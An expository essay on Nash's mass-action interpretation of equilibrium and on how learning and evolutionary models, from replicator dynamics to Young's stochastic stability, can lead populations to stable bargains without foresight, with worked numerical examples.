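# Nash's mass-action interpretation of equilibrium: can bargains arise without foresight?

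## Nash's two readings of equilibrium and the bargaining problem

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The American mathematician John Nash (1928–2015) defined its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, as a graduate student at Princeton, and shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own.

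The definition does not explain how anyone comes to play such a strategy. Nash's doctoral thesis of May 1950 gave two explanations. In the rationalistic one, players who know the whole game deduce the equilibrium before they act. In the other, which Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation, many people play the same game repeatedly, learn from experience which actions work best, and reach equilibrium without understanding the game.

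If Nash's mass-action explanation extends to bargaining, negotiators may not need to work out what the other side will accept, as people usually assume they do. Landlords and tenants, or hostile states, could arrive at stable divisions, contracts and truces that nobody planned, simply because each side kept to what had worked before. How far the explanation extends depends on some fairly exact assumptions, which Nash set out in about two pages of typescript.

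### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, the journal version of his thesis, Nash (1951) defined a game as a set of players, each with a finite list of actions ("pure strategies") and a payoff function. The function assigns a number to every combination of all the players' actions, measuring how much the player values the result. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. Write s for a full set of mixed strategies, one per player, and pᵢ(s) for player i's average payoff under s. An equilibrium is an s in which no player i could raise pᵢ(s) by switching strategies while the others keep theirs fixed. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, though sometimes only in mixed strategies.

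The payoff to a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs to the actions in it, so a player who puts any weight on an inferior action could do better by dropping it. Let cᵢₖ be the probability that player i takes action k in strategy profile s, and let pᵢₖ(s) be the payoff to that action when the others keep to s. Then s is an equilibrium if and only if, for every player i and every action k with cᵢₖ > 0, pᵢₖ(s) is the highest payoff i could get from any action. The mass-action argument depends on this condition.

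An example from the thesis has two players with two actions each. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both players want to coordinate, either on a and α or on b and β, but the row player does better under (b, β) and the column player under (a, α). Both pairs are equilibria. For instance, a row player who faces α gets 1 from a and −4 from b. There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which the row player chooses a with probability 1/4 and the column player chooses α with probability 3/8. These probabilities make each player indifferent between their two actions and give each an expected payoff of −1/4, which is less than either player would get from (a, α) or (b, β).

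### The mass-action reading

Nash (1950) began the "Motivation and Interpretation" section of his thesis, *Non-Cooperative Games* (starting on p. 21 of the typescript), by lowering the demands on the players. They need only gather evidence, as they play, on how well the available actions do relative to one another. They need not know the full structure of the game or have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes".

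Nash then described a setting with a population of participants for each position in the game. In the contract example, one population supplies the row players and another the column players. Each play of the game draws one member at random from each population. Within a population there is a stable average frequency with which members take each action. Since people in different positions do not collaborate, the chance of any combination of actions is the product of the separate frequencies. A population's frequencies are therefore formally the same as a mixed strategy, although no individual needs to randomise. If 3/8 of the column players always choose α and the rest always choose β, a row player faces the same odds as against a single opponent who picks α with probability 3/8.

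Nash takes the assumption that participants accumulate evidence to mean that those in position i learn the numbers pᵢₖ(s), the average payoff of each action against the current frequencies. They then use only the actions with the highest average payoff, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

Suppose half the column players choose α and half choose β. Action a then yields an average payoff of 0 and b yields −1, so row players who have learned this all choose a. Against a, α yields 2 and β yields −4, so the column players choosing β have reason to switch. An even split therefore cannot last among people who know the payoffs of their actions. The population can remain stable if everyone signs a–α or if everyone signs b–β.

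Nash's argument is short because he assumed so much. He proved that a population must be at an equilibrium if its frequencies are stable and its members have learned the payoffs. He gave no rule for how the frequencies change, so he did not prove that they ever settle. Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, a history of the concept's reception among economists, credits the thesis with an iterative process in which players gradually adjust towards higher payoffs. This reads too much into the text. Giocoli is more accurate in adding that the learning leads to an equilibrium if it leads to anything at all.

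The assumption about learning is also strong. Participants must know the payoff of every available action, including actions that nobody in their population takes any more, and it is hard to see how they could learn this from experience alone. A population of pure imitators can settle outside equilibrium for this reason, as the economist Jörgen Weibull pointed out in the Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994).

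Nash expected only "some sort of approximate equilibrium" in practice, because people's information, their use of it and the stability of the frequencies would all be imperfect. The populations need not be large, provided the assumptions still hold. He also thought that in some situations in economics or international politics, groups of interests are in effect "involved in a non-cooperative game without being aware of it", and that their unawareness helps make the situation truly non-cooperative. Presumably he meant that parties who do not realise they are playing against each other will not think of colluding. This remark is the closest he came to proposing the mass-action reading for firms and states, and he gave no example.

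### The rationalistic reading

The other interpretation applies to a game that people play only once, with no experience to learn from. Nash asked what conditions a "rational" prediction of the play would have to meet. It should be unique, and the players should be able to deduce it and make use of it. A player who knows the prediction should also have no reason to depart from it. This last condition leads to equilibrium, since any other prediction would give at least one player a reason to depart. To deduce the prediction, the players must know the full structure of the game. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

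Bargaining makes the demand for uniqueness hard to meet. Nash reserved the word "solution" for games whose equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if each player picks a strategy from any equilibrium, the result is also an equilibrium. Two-person games of pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, always have this property. The contract example lacks it, because a row player who aims at a–α and a column player who aims at b–β end up with −1 and −4. Nash listed the game as unsolvable, noted that "empirical tests show a tendency" towards a–α, and allowed that good heuristic reasons can sometimes narrow the set of equilibria. Later theorists developed that last idea extensively. Nash held that solutions have no great significance under the mass-action reading. This is understandable, because members of a population in which everybody signs a–α see that contract every day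 and do not have to deduce which one is in force.

### How the mass-action reading disappeared and came back

Neither interpretation reached the public in the 1950s. Nash announced the equilibrium concept in a one-page note in 1950. His 1951 article in the *Annals of Mathematics* reproduces most of the thesis but omits the interpretations, going straight from a worked example about poker to applications. Harold Kuhn, a Princeton mathematician who had known Nash since their student days, told the Stockholm seminar in 1994 that the two interpretations appear in no other publication by Nash. Kuhn asked him there why he had left them out. Kuhn and colleagues record that Nash could not remember, but thought the article might have been pruned to suit a mathematical journal.

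Kuhn's statement needs a small qualification. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, points out that Nash's first article on bargaining, published in 1950, already describes its solution as giving the "rational expectations" of the two bargainers. So, unlike the mass-action reading, something close to the rationalistic reading was in print from the start, in an article on bargaining.

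Others reached similar ideas without the thesis passage. Streb notes that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook, allowed that equilibria might describe real behaviour if people reached them by trial and error. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price applied much the same idea to animal fights, at first without noticing the connection with Nash. Economists rediscovered the passage only in the 1990s. Weibull did much to revive it, first in *The Mass-Action Interpretation of Nash Equilibrium* (1994) and then at the Nobel seminar, where he quoted the thesis pages at length. A 1996 collection of Nash's papers reprinted the missing section, and a facsimile of the whole thesis followed in 2002.

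Historians of economics disagree about what effect the omission had. Giocoli argues that economists of the 1950s wanted above all to know how an economy reaches equilibrium, and that they ignored Nash for decades because the omitted pages were the ones that addressed this question. The game theorist Ken Binmore had argued the reverse, that the mass-action story would have put economists off because it resembled an older theory of competition that they already thought naive. Giocoli has the better evidence on what economists of the period were working on, but nobody can test how they would have responded to the omitted pages. Either way, most of those who built the theory of bargaining had only the rationalistic reading available to them.

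### The bargaining problem

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem*, which grew out of an undergraduate essay for a course in international economics, concerns two parties who can both gain by agreeing but whose interests differ over which agreement to make. Orthodox economists regarded the outcome as indeterminate, a matter of the parties' skill. Nash instead laid down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet:

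- It should not depend on the scale on which one measures each party's utility.
- No other feasible agreement should be better for both.
- Parties in symmetrical positions should gain equally.
- Striking out options that the parties would not have chosen anyway should change nothing.

Only the Nash bargaining solution meets all four. It is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. If u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under an agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one, the solution maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

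The condition about removed options has drawn the most criticism. Nash defended it by suggesting that a proposed deal competes mainly with small modifications of itself and hardly at all with very different deals. This defence would suit parties who proceed by trial and error at least as well as parties who calculate. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the condition in 1975 and proposed instead the efficient division that gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could get. Suppose that two parties share 100, value money equally, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Both solutions give 50 each. If a rule then bars the second party from taking more than 50, the Nash solution stays at 50 each, because the rule removes only divisions that the parties had not chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about 67 for the first party and 33 for the second, which is two thirds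 of the most each could now get.

Conditions of this kind pick out a division without describing how anyone reaches it. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, therefore derived the solution a second time by modeling the negotiation as a non-cooperative game. Duman and Trockel trace the Nash program, the project of explaining agreements as equilibria of an explicit bargaining procedure, to the 1953 version of that paper. Nash offered the mass-action reading for games without coalitions or prior communication, so it too can apply to bargaining only after someone has modeled the haggling as moves in the game.

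The simplest such procedure is the Nash demand game. Two parties simultaneously demand shares of a surplus. Each gets what it demanded if the demands total no more than the surplus, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the surplus is 100 and the parties come from two populations, with everyone in the first asking for 60. Members of the second population get what they ask for if they ask for 40 or less, and nothing if they ask for more. Those who have learned this will ask for 40, and the best demand against 40 is 60. The same holds for any other pair of demands that adds up to 100, such as 90 and 10.

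Some equilibria are wasteful. If two thirds of each population demand 40 and one third demand 60, each demand brings 40 on average and no other demand brings more. But both sides get nothing in one meeting in nine, and pairs average only 80 of the 100 between them.

In the closely related contract game, two parties each name a contract and are paid under it only if they name the same one. Every contract that both prefer to having none is an equilibrium. So even if experience reliably brings bargainers to an equilibrium, it might be almost any division, and predicting which one would require a further argument.

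Nash had such an argument for the demand game, which relies on smoothing the sharp boundary between compatible and incompatible demands. Let h(x₁, x₂) be the probability that demands x₁ and x₂ are compatible. It equals 1 when they fit within the surplus and falls rapidly towards zero beyond it. A party that demands x₁ against x₂ now expects x₁h. Any pair of demands that maximises x₁x₂h is an equilibrium of the smoothed game, because the first party takes x₂ as fixed, so the x₁ that maximises x₁x₂h also maximises x₁h. The same holds for the second party. As the smoothing shrinks, these pairs converge on the division that maximises x₁x₂, which is the Nash solution. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, the game theorist Eric van Damme explained the smoothing as representing the parties' uncertainty about such things as information and utility scales. It is a robustness test that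 a theorist applies from outside the game, and Nash did not show that people who learn from experience would reach the division that passes it.

### Four grades of foresight

Foresight means choosing an act by predicting how others will respond to it. Parties can lack it in different ways, and the way they lack it may affect which bargains they can reach.

| Grade | How the party comes to act | What it must know |
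|---|---|---|
| Inherited behaviour | It acts as its parents did, and types that do well leave more offspring | Nothing |
| Copying or reinforcement | It imitates others who do well, or repeats what has paid | The results of actions it has seen or tried |
| Best reply to past play | It takes the action that would have paid best against what others did before | Others' past actions and its own payoffs |
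| Prediction of responses | It works out how others will react, and chooses with that in mind | Others' aims, or at least their habits of response |

The replicator dynamics is the standard model of both inheritance and imitation. Under it, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The equation is the same whether successful individuals leave more children or attract more imitators, although the speed of change differs greatly.

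The distinction between best reply and prediction has caused the most argument, and it is much older than Nash. In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot imagined two owners of mineral springs, each of whom sets the output that is best against the other's current output. In Streb's numerical version, the price equals 8 minus total output and costs are zero. If the first owner starts at 4, the second does best with 2. The first then does best with 3, the second moves to 2.5, and the outputs converge to the equilibrium of about 2.67 each, where both owners earn 7.1. The first owner's cut from 4 to 3 would raise income from 8 to 9 if the rival stayed at 2, but the rival responds by producing more. An owner who foresaw the whole sequence would have kept output at 4 and continued to earn 8.

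Critics of Cournot, including William Fellner in 1949, objected that sensible owners would not keep ignoring the reactions they provoke. Streb replies that the critics assumed the owners know the structure of the market, which would make the behaviour foolish, and that Nash's mass-action reading removes the puzzle by assuming they do not. This reply works for a while, but an owner who sees the rival expand after every retreat has evidence about the rival as well as the market, and an owner who learns from experience could learn from that too.

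Nash's participants, who learn the average payoff of each action and then choose the best, behave much like Cournot's owners. But they have a better reason not to predict responses, because each meets a stranger drawn at random from a large population, and nothing one of them does today affects what the next opponent will do tomorrow. This reasoning doesn't hold in the cases Nash himself raised, small populations and rival interests in international politics, where the same few parties face each other again and can remember what happened last time.

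## The case that experience alone leads to equilibrium

Nash left open whether populations that start away from equilibrium would ever reach it. Later theorists partly answered this question by specifying rules for how people change their behaviour and working out where each rule leads.

The economist George Mailath considers learning the best available reason to expect equilibrium. *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (Mailath 1997) compares it with three other reasons, and one of its examples is a wage negotiation. An employer and a worker each name a high or a low wage, and the worker gets the job only if they name the same one. They could agree on a wage beforehand, but that talk would itself be bargaining, and a theorist would still have to explain its outcome. They could both rely on a theory that predicts a unique outcome, but we lack such a theory. Or one choice might be obvious to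 both, as an equal split often is, but neither the high wage nor the low one stands out here. Learning doesn't depend on any of these, though it does require people to play the same game, or similar ones, many times.

Mailath's naive learners do not consider that their own behaviour may affect what their opponents do later, and they usually overlook that their opponents are adjusting too.

### Drifting towards what pays better

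Weibull gave the mass-action interpretation a precise form at the 1994 seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. In his model, populations are infinitely large, and each member sticks to one action but reviews that choice at random moments. The randomness in individual choices averages out across so many people, so the share using each action changes smoothly and follows a differential equation.

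Weibull first considered what he called innovative adaptation, which requires only that whenever some action pays more than the average in its population, at least one such action gains users, even if nobody was using it before. Under any rule of this kind, every resting point is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a state is not an equilibrium. Then some people are using an inferior action, which pulls their population's average below the payoff of the best action. Some above-average action must therefore be gaining users, so the population is not at rest.

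The condition requires only that people drift, on average, towards an action that does better than average. They need not know anything about the other side's payoffs, find their best action or even rank their actions. Weibull also extended the result to populations that remember what each action earned in the past.

Nash had in fact written down a rule of this type in 1951, as a device for proving that equilibria exist. Let φᵢₖ be the amount by which action k beats the average payoff in population i, or zero if it does not. The rule replaces each share cᵢₖ with

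(cᵢₖ + φᵢₖ) / (1 + the sum of all the φ's in population i).

The rule adds a bonus to the share of every action that beats the average, then divides so that the shares add up to 1 again. The shares stay the same only if no action beats the average, which is the condition for an equilibrium. If both populations in the contract example start evenly split, a beats the row players' average by 1/2, so applying the rule once raises the share of a from 1/2 to 2/3. It also raises the share of α among the column players from 1/2 to 3/4. Nash did not present the rule as a description of behaviour, and the proof does not show where repeated applications would lead.

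### Imitation and the replicator equation

Weibull thought that innovative rules went somewhat beyond the spirit of the mass-action reading, because they presume a certain amount of calculation. He therefore turned to people who only imitate. They switch between actions already in use, and they judge those actions by how well they are doing now. The change in an action's share is then its current share multiplied by a growth rate:

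dcᵢₖ/dt = cᵢₖ · gᵢₖ(s).

If cᵢₖ is zero, it remains zero however well action k would have done. A resting point therefore need not be an equilibrium. Suppose every row player in the contract example chooses a and every column player chooses β. Their payoffs are −1 and −4, and either side would gain by switching. But a column player looking for someone to copy sees only β, so the populations stay where they are.

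Weibull showed that this trouble is confined to missing actions. He assumed that whenever some action pays more than the average, at least one such action has a positive growth rate. Three results follow:

- A resting point at which every action is in use is an equilibrium.
- A dynamically stable state, meaning one that small disturbances do not upset, is an equilibrium even if some actions are missing from it.
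- If a population starts with every action in use and its shares converge, they converge to an equilibrium.

The second result holds because the disturbances include a few people arriving who use a missing action. If that action has a higher payoff, its share grows and the population leaves the old state. In the bad state just described, a few column players who tried α would get 2 instead of −4, and others would copy them. The third result follows by contradiction. If some action had an above-average payoff at the limit, its share would keep growing by a roughly constant percentage as the population approached the limit, so the shares could not converge there.

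The best-known imitative rule is the replicator dynamics:

dcᵢₖ/dt = cᵢₖ · [pᵢₖ(s) − pᵢ(s)].

The left side is the rate at which the share of population i using action k changes. On the right, cᵢₖ is the current share, pᵢₖ(s) is the action's payoff against the current behavior of the other populations, and pᵢ(s) is the average payoff in population i. If 20% of a population use an action whose payoff is 0.5 above the average, their share grows at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time.

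The replicator dynamics models imitation as well as inheritance, because a simple form of copying leads to the same equation. Suppose a person who reviews their action looks at one other member of the population, picked at random. If that member is doing better, the person copies their action with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. The flow from action j to action k, minus any flow back, is then proportional to cⱼcₖ(pₖ − pⱼ). Summing over j gives cₖ times the difference between pₖ and the average payoff, which is the replicator equation. Jonas Björnerstedt and Weibull established the link in 1996, as the economist Ana Ania recounts in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*. These imitators know their own payoff and one other person's, but need not know that they are in a game.

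### Which contract the populations sign

Nash's fifth example, the contract example, shows what the replicator dynamics can and cannot determine. Let x be the share of row players who choose a, and y the share of column players who choose α.

A row player who chooses a gets 1 with probability y and −1 otherwise, an average of 2y − 1. Choosing b yields −4 with probability y and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 − 6y. The advantage of a is therefore 8y − 3, which is positive once y exceeds 3/8. In the same way, a column player gets 3x − 1 from α and 1 − 5x from β, so α has an advantage of 8x − 2 and pays better once x exceeds 1/4. The replicator equations become

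dx/dt = x(1 − x)(8y − 3) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(8x − 2).

If both shares start above their thresholds, both rise until everyone signs a–α. If both start below, both fall until everyone signs b–β. So two pairs of populations with the same payoffs and learning habits can end up with different contracts only because their starting shares differed. One of these contracts favours the column players and the other favours the row players.

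When one share starts above its threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on which share crosses its threshold first. Suppose x = 0.2 and y = 0.5. Enough column players choose α to make a the better action, so x rises, but too few row players choose a to support α, so y falls. If both sides revise equally often, x passes 1/4 while y is still about 0.48, and everyone ends up signing a–α. If the column players revise ten times as often, y drops below 3/8 first and the populations end at b–β. In this case, most row players and half the column players were holding out for the contract their own side prefers, and the side that adapted faster gave way without anyone intending to concede.

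The thresholds favour (a, α). If every combination of starting shares were equally likely, both shares would start above their thresholds 47% of the time and both below only 9% of the time. This fits Nash's remark that tests tended towards (a, α). In the seminar of Kuhn and colleagues, Van Damme explains the tendency by risk. If only one player leaves (a, α), the row player would lose 5 or the column player would lose 6, a product of 30. At (b, β) the losses are 3 and 2, a product of 6. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used this comparison to choose between equilibria by reasoning, but the same four losses also determine the thresholds for people who do not reason at all. The thresholds are 3/(3 + 5) = 3/8 and 2/(2 + 6) = 1/4.

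The mixed equilibrium, at x = 1/4 and y = 3/8, is also a resting point, but almost any small disturbance pushes the populations away from it towards one of the two contracts. Experience would therefore rarely leave people there. Small populations may also rule out such equilibria. According to *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011), some equilibria have no counterpart as the average play of a finite population. In games with two actions a side, the mixed equilibria with such a counterpart are those in which no small group of newcomers can do better than the existing members.

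In this example one can also prove that the populations settle. Consider the quantity

P = 2 − 3x − 2y + 8xy.

As x rises, P changes at the rate 8y − 3, which equals the advantage of a. As y rises, P changes at the rate 8x − 2, the advantage of α. As long as people move only towards the action that has the higher payoff, P goes up. It cannot exceed 5, its value when everyone signs a–α. Because P cannot return to an earlier level, the populations cannot cycle.

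Game theorists call a game with such a function a potential game, and several convergence theorems apply to this class. Zino and Como (2017), in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, studied imitators who know only their own payoff and those of the people they meet. They proved that such a population approaches the equilibria of the game restricted to the strategies present at the start. So if nobody offers a certain contract at the start, the population will not find it by imitation.

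Bargaining games with more options are usually not potential games. In one contract game, the three contracts are worth 3 and 1, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3 to the two sides. The sides rank the contracts in opposite orders, so no single function can track both sides' gains, even if their payoffs are rescaled. A weaker result still holds for every contract that both sides prefer to no contract. Once nearly everyone on both sides names the same contract, a person who names it almost always reaches an agreement, while a person who names another almost never does. The few dissenters do worse than average, so their share shrinks. Experience therefore preserves an established contract, including an unequal one, even where no theorem guarantees that people starting from disorder would reach it.

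### Learning from records and from habit

The replicator dynamics follows whole populations. Other models describe how one person learns. The oldest of these is fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951 as a way to compute solutions to games. Each player counts how often the opponents have taken each action, treats these frequencies as a forecast, and chooses the best reply to it. In the contract example, a row player who has met α in four of ten past games expects it with probability 40%. That is more than 3/8, so the player chooses a.

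If the frequencies settle under fictitious play, they settle at an equilibrium, because each player is by then choosing a best reply to frequencies very close to the final ones. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that they do settle in two-person games of pure conflict. Others later proved the same for almost all games with two players and two actions each, a class that includes the contract example. Players need a record of the other side's past actions and must know their own payoff from each combination of actions, but not the other side's payoffs. They forecast only by assuming that their opponents will carry on as before. That assumption is false while the opponents are still learning, but becomes accurate as they stop.

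Reinforcement learning requires less of a player, who need not see what the opponent did or know that there is an opponent. In the version that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev made standard in the 1990s, each action has a strength. A player chooses an action with a probability proportional to its strength, then adds the payoff to that strength. Payoffs must be positive, so we add 5 to every payoff in the contract example. A row player whose two actions each have a strength of 10 is equally likely to choose either. If the player tries a, meets α and receives 6, the strength of a rises to 16 and the chance of choosing it again rises to 16/26, or about 62%. On average, the probabilities move in the direction that the replicator equation gives, but more and more slowly as the strengths build up.

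### Equilibrium on little information

Each rule described so far has a drawback as a basis for reaching equilibrium through experience alone. Imitation takes very little information, but a population can get stuck if nobody in it is using a better action. Switching immediately to the best reply avoids that problem, but people must know the payoff of every action, and a tiny change in how often the other side plays each action can change their choice. Nash's rule produces smoother changes, but people must know the average payoff in their population, which nobody is likely to tell them.

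The economist William Sandholm showed that one can avoid all of these problems at once. In his model, a person who gets a chance to switch picks an alternative at random from the full list of actions and, if it pays more than the current action, switches to it with some positive probability. In any game, such a population is at rest exactly when it is at a Nash equilibrium. People using a best action never leave it. Anyone using an inferior action has some chance of switching to a best one, so the number of people using best actions grows as long as anyone uses an inferior one. The simplest such rule was already familiar in transport research, where M. J. Smith had used it in 1984 to study drivers who switch between routes.

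Sandholm also found that if people usually copy others but sometimes consider an action picked at random, no matter how rarely they do so, the resting points are again exactly the equilibria.

| Rule | What a person does | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Chooses the best reply to the opponents' average past behaviour | The opponents' past actions, and what each of their own actions pays against each of them |
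| Nash's rule | Moves towards actions that beat the average | The payoffs of the alternatives and the population's average payoff |
| Random comparison | Picks an alternative at random and may switch if it pays more | The payoffs of two actions |
| Imitation | Looks at another member and may copy them if they are doing better | Their own payoff and one other person's |
| Reinforcement | Repeats what has paid | Their own past payoffs |

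As with random comparison, the resting points of the rule in Lahkar and Sandholm's *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games* (2008) are exactly the Nash equilibria. Under this rule, people abandon an action faster the fewer users it has. Lahkar and Sandholm proved that populations following it converge in potential games and in "stable" games, where an action, such as taking a particular road, tends to become less attractive as more people choose it. In bargaining, by contrast, a contract becomes more attractive to one side as more people on the other side sign it. No reasonable rule of adjustment converges in every game.

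Sandholm's result also depends on people knowing the payoff of an action they are not using. He suggested that they could try it briefly or ask others about it. This is plausible for a commuter, who learns most of what there is to know about a road by driving down it once. Sandholm regarded cases like this, in which everyone who takes an action gets the same payoff, as the most natural setting for his model. But a bargainer's payoff depends on whom they meet. A column player who tries α once gets either 2 or −1, so even though the rule requires little knowledge of the game, they need many trials to learn the average payoff, and will lose a deal in some of them.

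### Selection in place of foresight

In the same year as Nash's thesis, the American economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that competition can produce the adjustment economists usually attribute to calculation. He began by objecting that "maximise profits" is useless advice under uncertainty, because each decision open to a firm has a range of possible results, the ranges overlap, and nobody can tell in advance which decision will turn out best. But firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasons for their decisions.

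Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, with petrol stations on only one road. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will eventually still be driving, although no driver planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes without any driver changing course. He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully reports that it did not change its workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to machinery now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm comes to use less labour.

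He then allowed for some purposeful behaviour. Businesses copy what seems to have worked for others, and he thought that many conventional practices, such as standard mark-ups, began as imitations of past success and became rules. Businesses copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes are improvements, which others then copy. Such mistakes are a plausible answer to the problem of missing actions in Weibull's imitative populations, because they keep introducing behaviour that nobody was using.

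Weibull compared Nash's argument to Milton Friedman's 1953 defence of economic theory. Friedman held that economists may treat firms as if they maximised their returns, even though no manager solves the equations, because firms that fall far short of the maximum are unlikely to survive. The arguments are similar, but Alchian was more cautious than Friedman about how far selection goes. A firm survives by making a profit, which only requires doing better than its actual competitors, who may all be doing badly. Trial and error can also stop too early. Alchian compared it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. And when conditions keep changing, a firm cannot tell whether a new policy worked better than the old one would have.

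Weibull also noted that Friedman had in mind markets where firms do not act strategically towards one another. In a bargain, by contrast, what survives on one side depends on what the other side does. Selection can explain why the demands of landlords and tenants come to fit together. But it would preserve an even split of the harvest as readily as one that gives the landlords 60%, so it does not explain which split they end up with.

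## The case that experience also settles how a surplus is divided

If experience preserves whatever split two populations have arrived at, something else must explain why some splits are common and others rare. The economist H. Peyton Young proposed an explanation in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993). In his model, people occasionally make mistakes, and enough mistakes close together can move the populations to a different split. Some splits take more mistakes to upset than others, so over a very long period the populations spend most of their time at the one hardest to upset. Under Young's assumptions, this is the Nash bargaining solution, although nobody in the model calculates it or knows what the other side wants.

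### Counting mistakes

The contract example in Nash's thesis is small enough to show the method. Suppose that everyone signs a–α, and that each person looks at eight past choices by the other population before choosing. A row player does at least as well with b once no more than 3/8 of the sample shows α, so five of the eight column choices must have been β by mistake. Column players have no reason to switch to β until six of the eight row choices they see are b by mistake. Leaving a–α therefore takes at least five mistakes, or 5/8 of a sample.

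Leaving b–β is easier, because a column player may switch to α when only two of eight row players (1/4) have chosen a by mistake. Row players who then see enough α in their own samples switch to a, and the populations move to a–α.

If each person makes a mistake once in 100 choices, a run of two mistakes has a 1 in 10,000 chance and a run of five has a 1 in 10 billion chance. The populations would therefore leave b–β roughly a million times as readily as a–α, and would spend nearly all their time at a–α. The ratio grows without limit as mistakes become rarer.

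Both contracts are conventions, patterns that sustain themselves because each member does best by following them as long as most others do. Only a–α is stochastically stable, which means it remains common in the long run when mistakes are possible but very rare. One reason for the tendency towards a–α that Nash reported is that a larger range of starting points leads there. Stochastic stability gives a second reason, which relies on the count of mistakes and does not depend on where the populations began.

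### How the populations bargain

Young applied the same method to the Nash demand game. Sawa (2021), in *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability*, sets out the process. There are two large populations, say landlords and tenants, and a record of the demands in the last m meetings. Each period goes as follows:

1. One landlord and one tenant, drawn at random, meet to divide a surplus. They may demand any multiple of a small step d.
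2. Each looks at a random sample of k demands that the other side made in the recorded meetings.
3. Each makes the demand that would have paid best on average against that sample.
4. With a small probability, a person ignores the sample and makes a demand at random.
5. The new pair of demands enters the record and the oldest pair drops out.

In step 3, a tenant makes a myopic best reply to past demands, without knowing how landlords value their shares or considering how they will react.

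Without the mistakes in step 4, the process always ends at a convention in which every recorded meeting shows the same efficient split, provided that nobody samples more than half the record. The process can get there by chance. Several landlords in a row may draw the same sample and so make the same demand. Several tenants may then draw samples that contain only this run, and all reply with the demand that exactly fits it. Because samples cover at most half the record, the old sample is still available to the landlords while the run builds up. Since this sequence of events always has some chance of happening, it will happen eventually. Once the whole record is uniform, every sample is the same and nobody has a reason to change.

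So far the result is the same as before, and any efficient split that gives both sides something can become the convention. Mistakes distinguish one split from another.

### Why the hardest split to upset is Nash's

Let the surplus be 1, and suppose that by convention side A gets x and side B gets y = 1 − x. A member of A draws a sample in which a fraction q of the Bs mistakenly demanded one step more than y. If this person goes on demanding x, the deal fails with probability q, so the expected utility is (1 − q)u(x). Demanding x − d secures u(x − d) in every case. Giving way is the better choice once q reaches

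[u(x) − u(x − d)] / u(x), which for small d is about d · u′(x)/u(x).

The numerator is the loss from the concession, and the denominator is the loss from a failed deal. It takes fewer mistakes to make a side with a large share give way, because it would lose more from a failed deal and less from a small concession. For B, with utility v, the corresponding fraction is about d · v′(y)/v(y).

As x rises, A's resistance falls and B's rises. The convention is only as secure as the side that gives way more easily, so the most secure split is the one at which both sides resist equally:

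u′(x)/u(x) = v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x).

An x that meets this condition also maximises the product u(x)·v(1 − x), so it is the Nash bargaining solution when both sides get nothing without a deal.

For a numerical case, let u(x) = x, so that A values every unit equally, and let v(y) = √y, so that each further unit matters less to B. Economists call a party like B risk averse, because it would accept a fairly small certain share to avoid gambling on a larger one. With steps of 0.1, the exact fractions are:

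| A's share | B's share | A gives way when this share of its sample overdemands | B gives way when this share of its sample overdemands | Easiest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% | 9% | towards A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% | towards A |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 17% | 13% | towards A |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 14% | 18% | towards B |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 13% | 29% | towards B |

At an even split, a B who holds out risks √0.5, about 0.71, for a step worth only about 0.07. Bs give way after fewer mistakes by As than As do after mistakes by Bs, so the convention tends to shift in A's favour. The shift stops when A gets 0.7, where the easier of the two ways out requires mistakes in 14% of a sample, more than at any other split in the table. With finer steps, the stable split approaches 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. At exactly 2/3 with steps of 0.1, A would give way at 15% and B at 16%. Risk aversion leaves the Bs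 with a smaller share even though no A ever learns that they are risk averse.

These figures cover mistakes of a single step. A bigger overdemand must be made more often to move the other side, since it asks for a larger concession. From the even split, Bs who asked for 0.2 too much would have to fill 40% of an A's sample before the A gave way. Underdemands can also upset a convention, by tempting the other side to ask for more. If As mistakenly asked for only 0.1, a B might try for 0.9, but such As would have to make up about 75% of the B's sample to make this worthwhile. Sawa compares all four routes, overdemanding and underdemanding by each side. As the steps get smaller, the number of mistakes needed for a one-step concession shrinks in proportion, while the number needed for the tempting route does not. When the steps are small enough, the route out of any convention that takes the fewest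 mistakes therefore leads to the split next to it.

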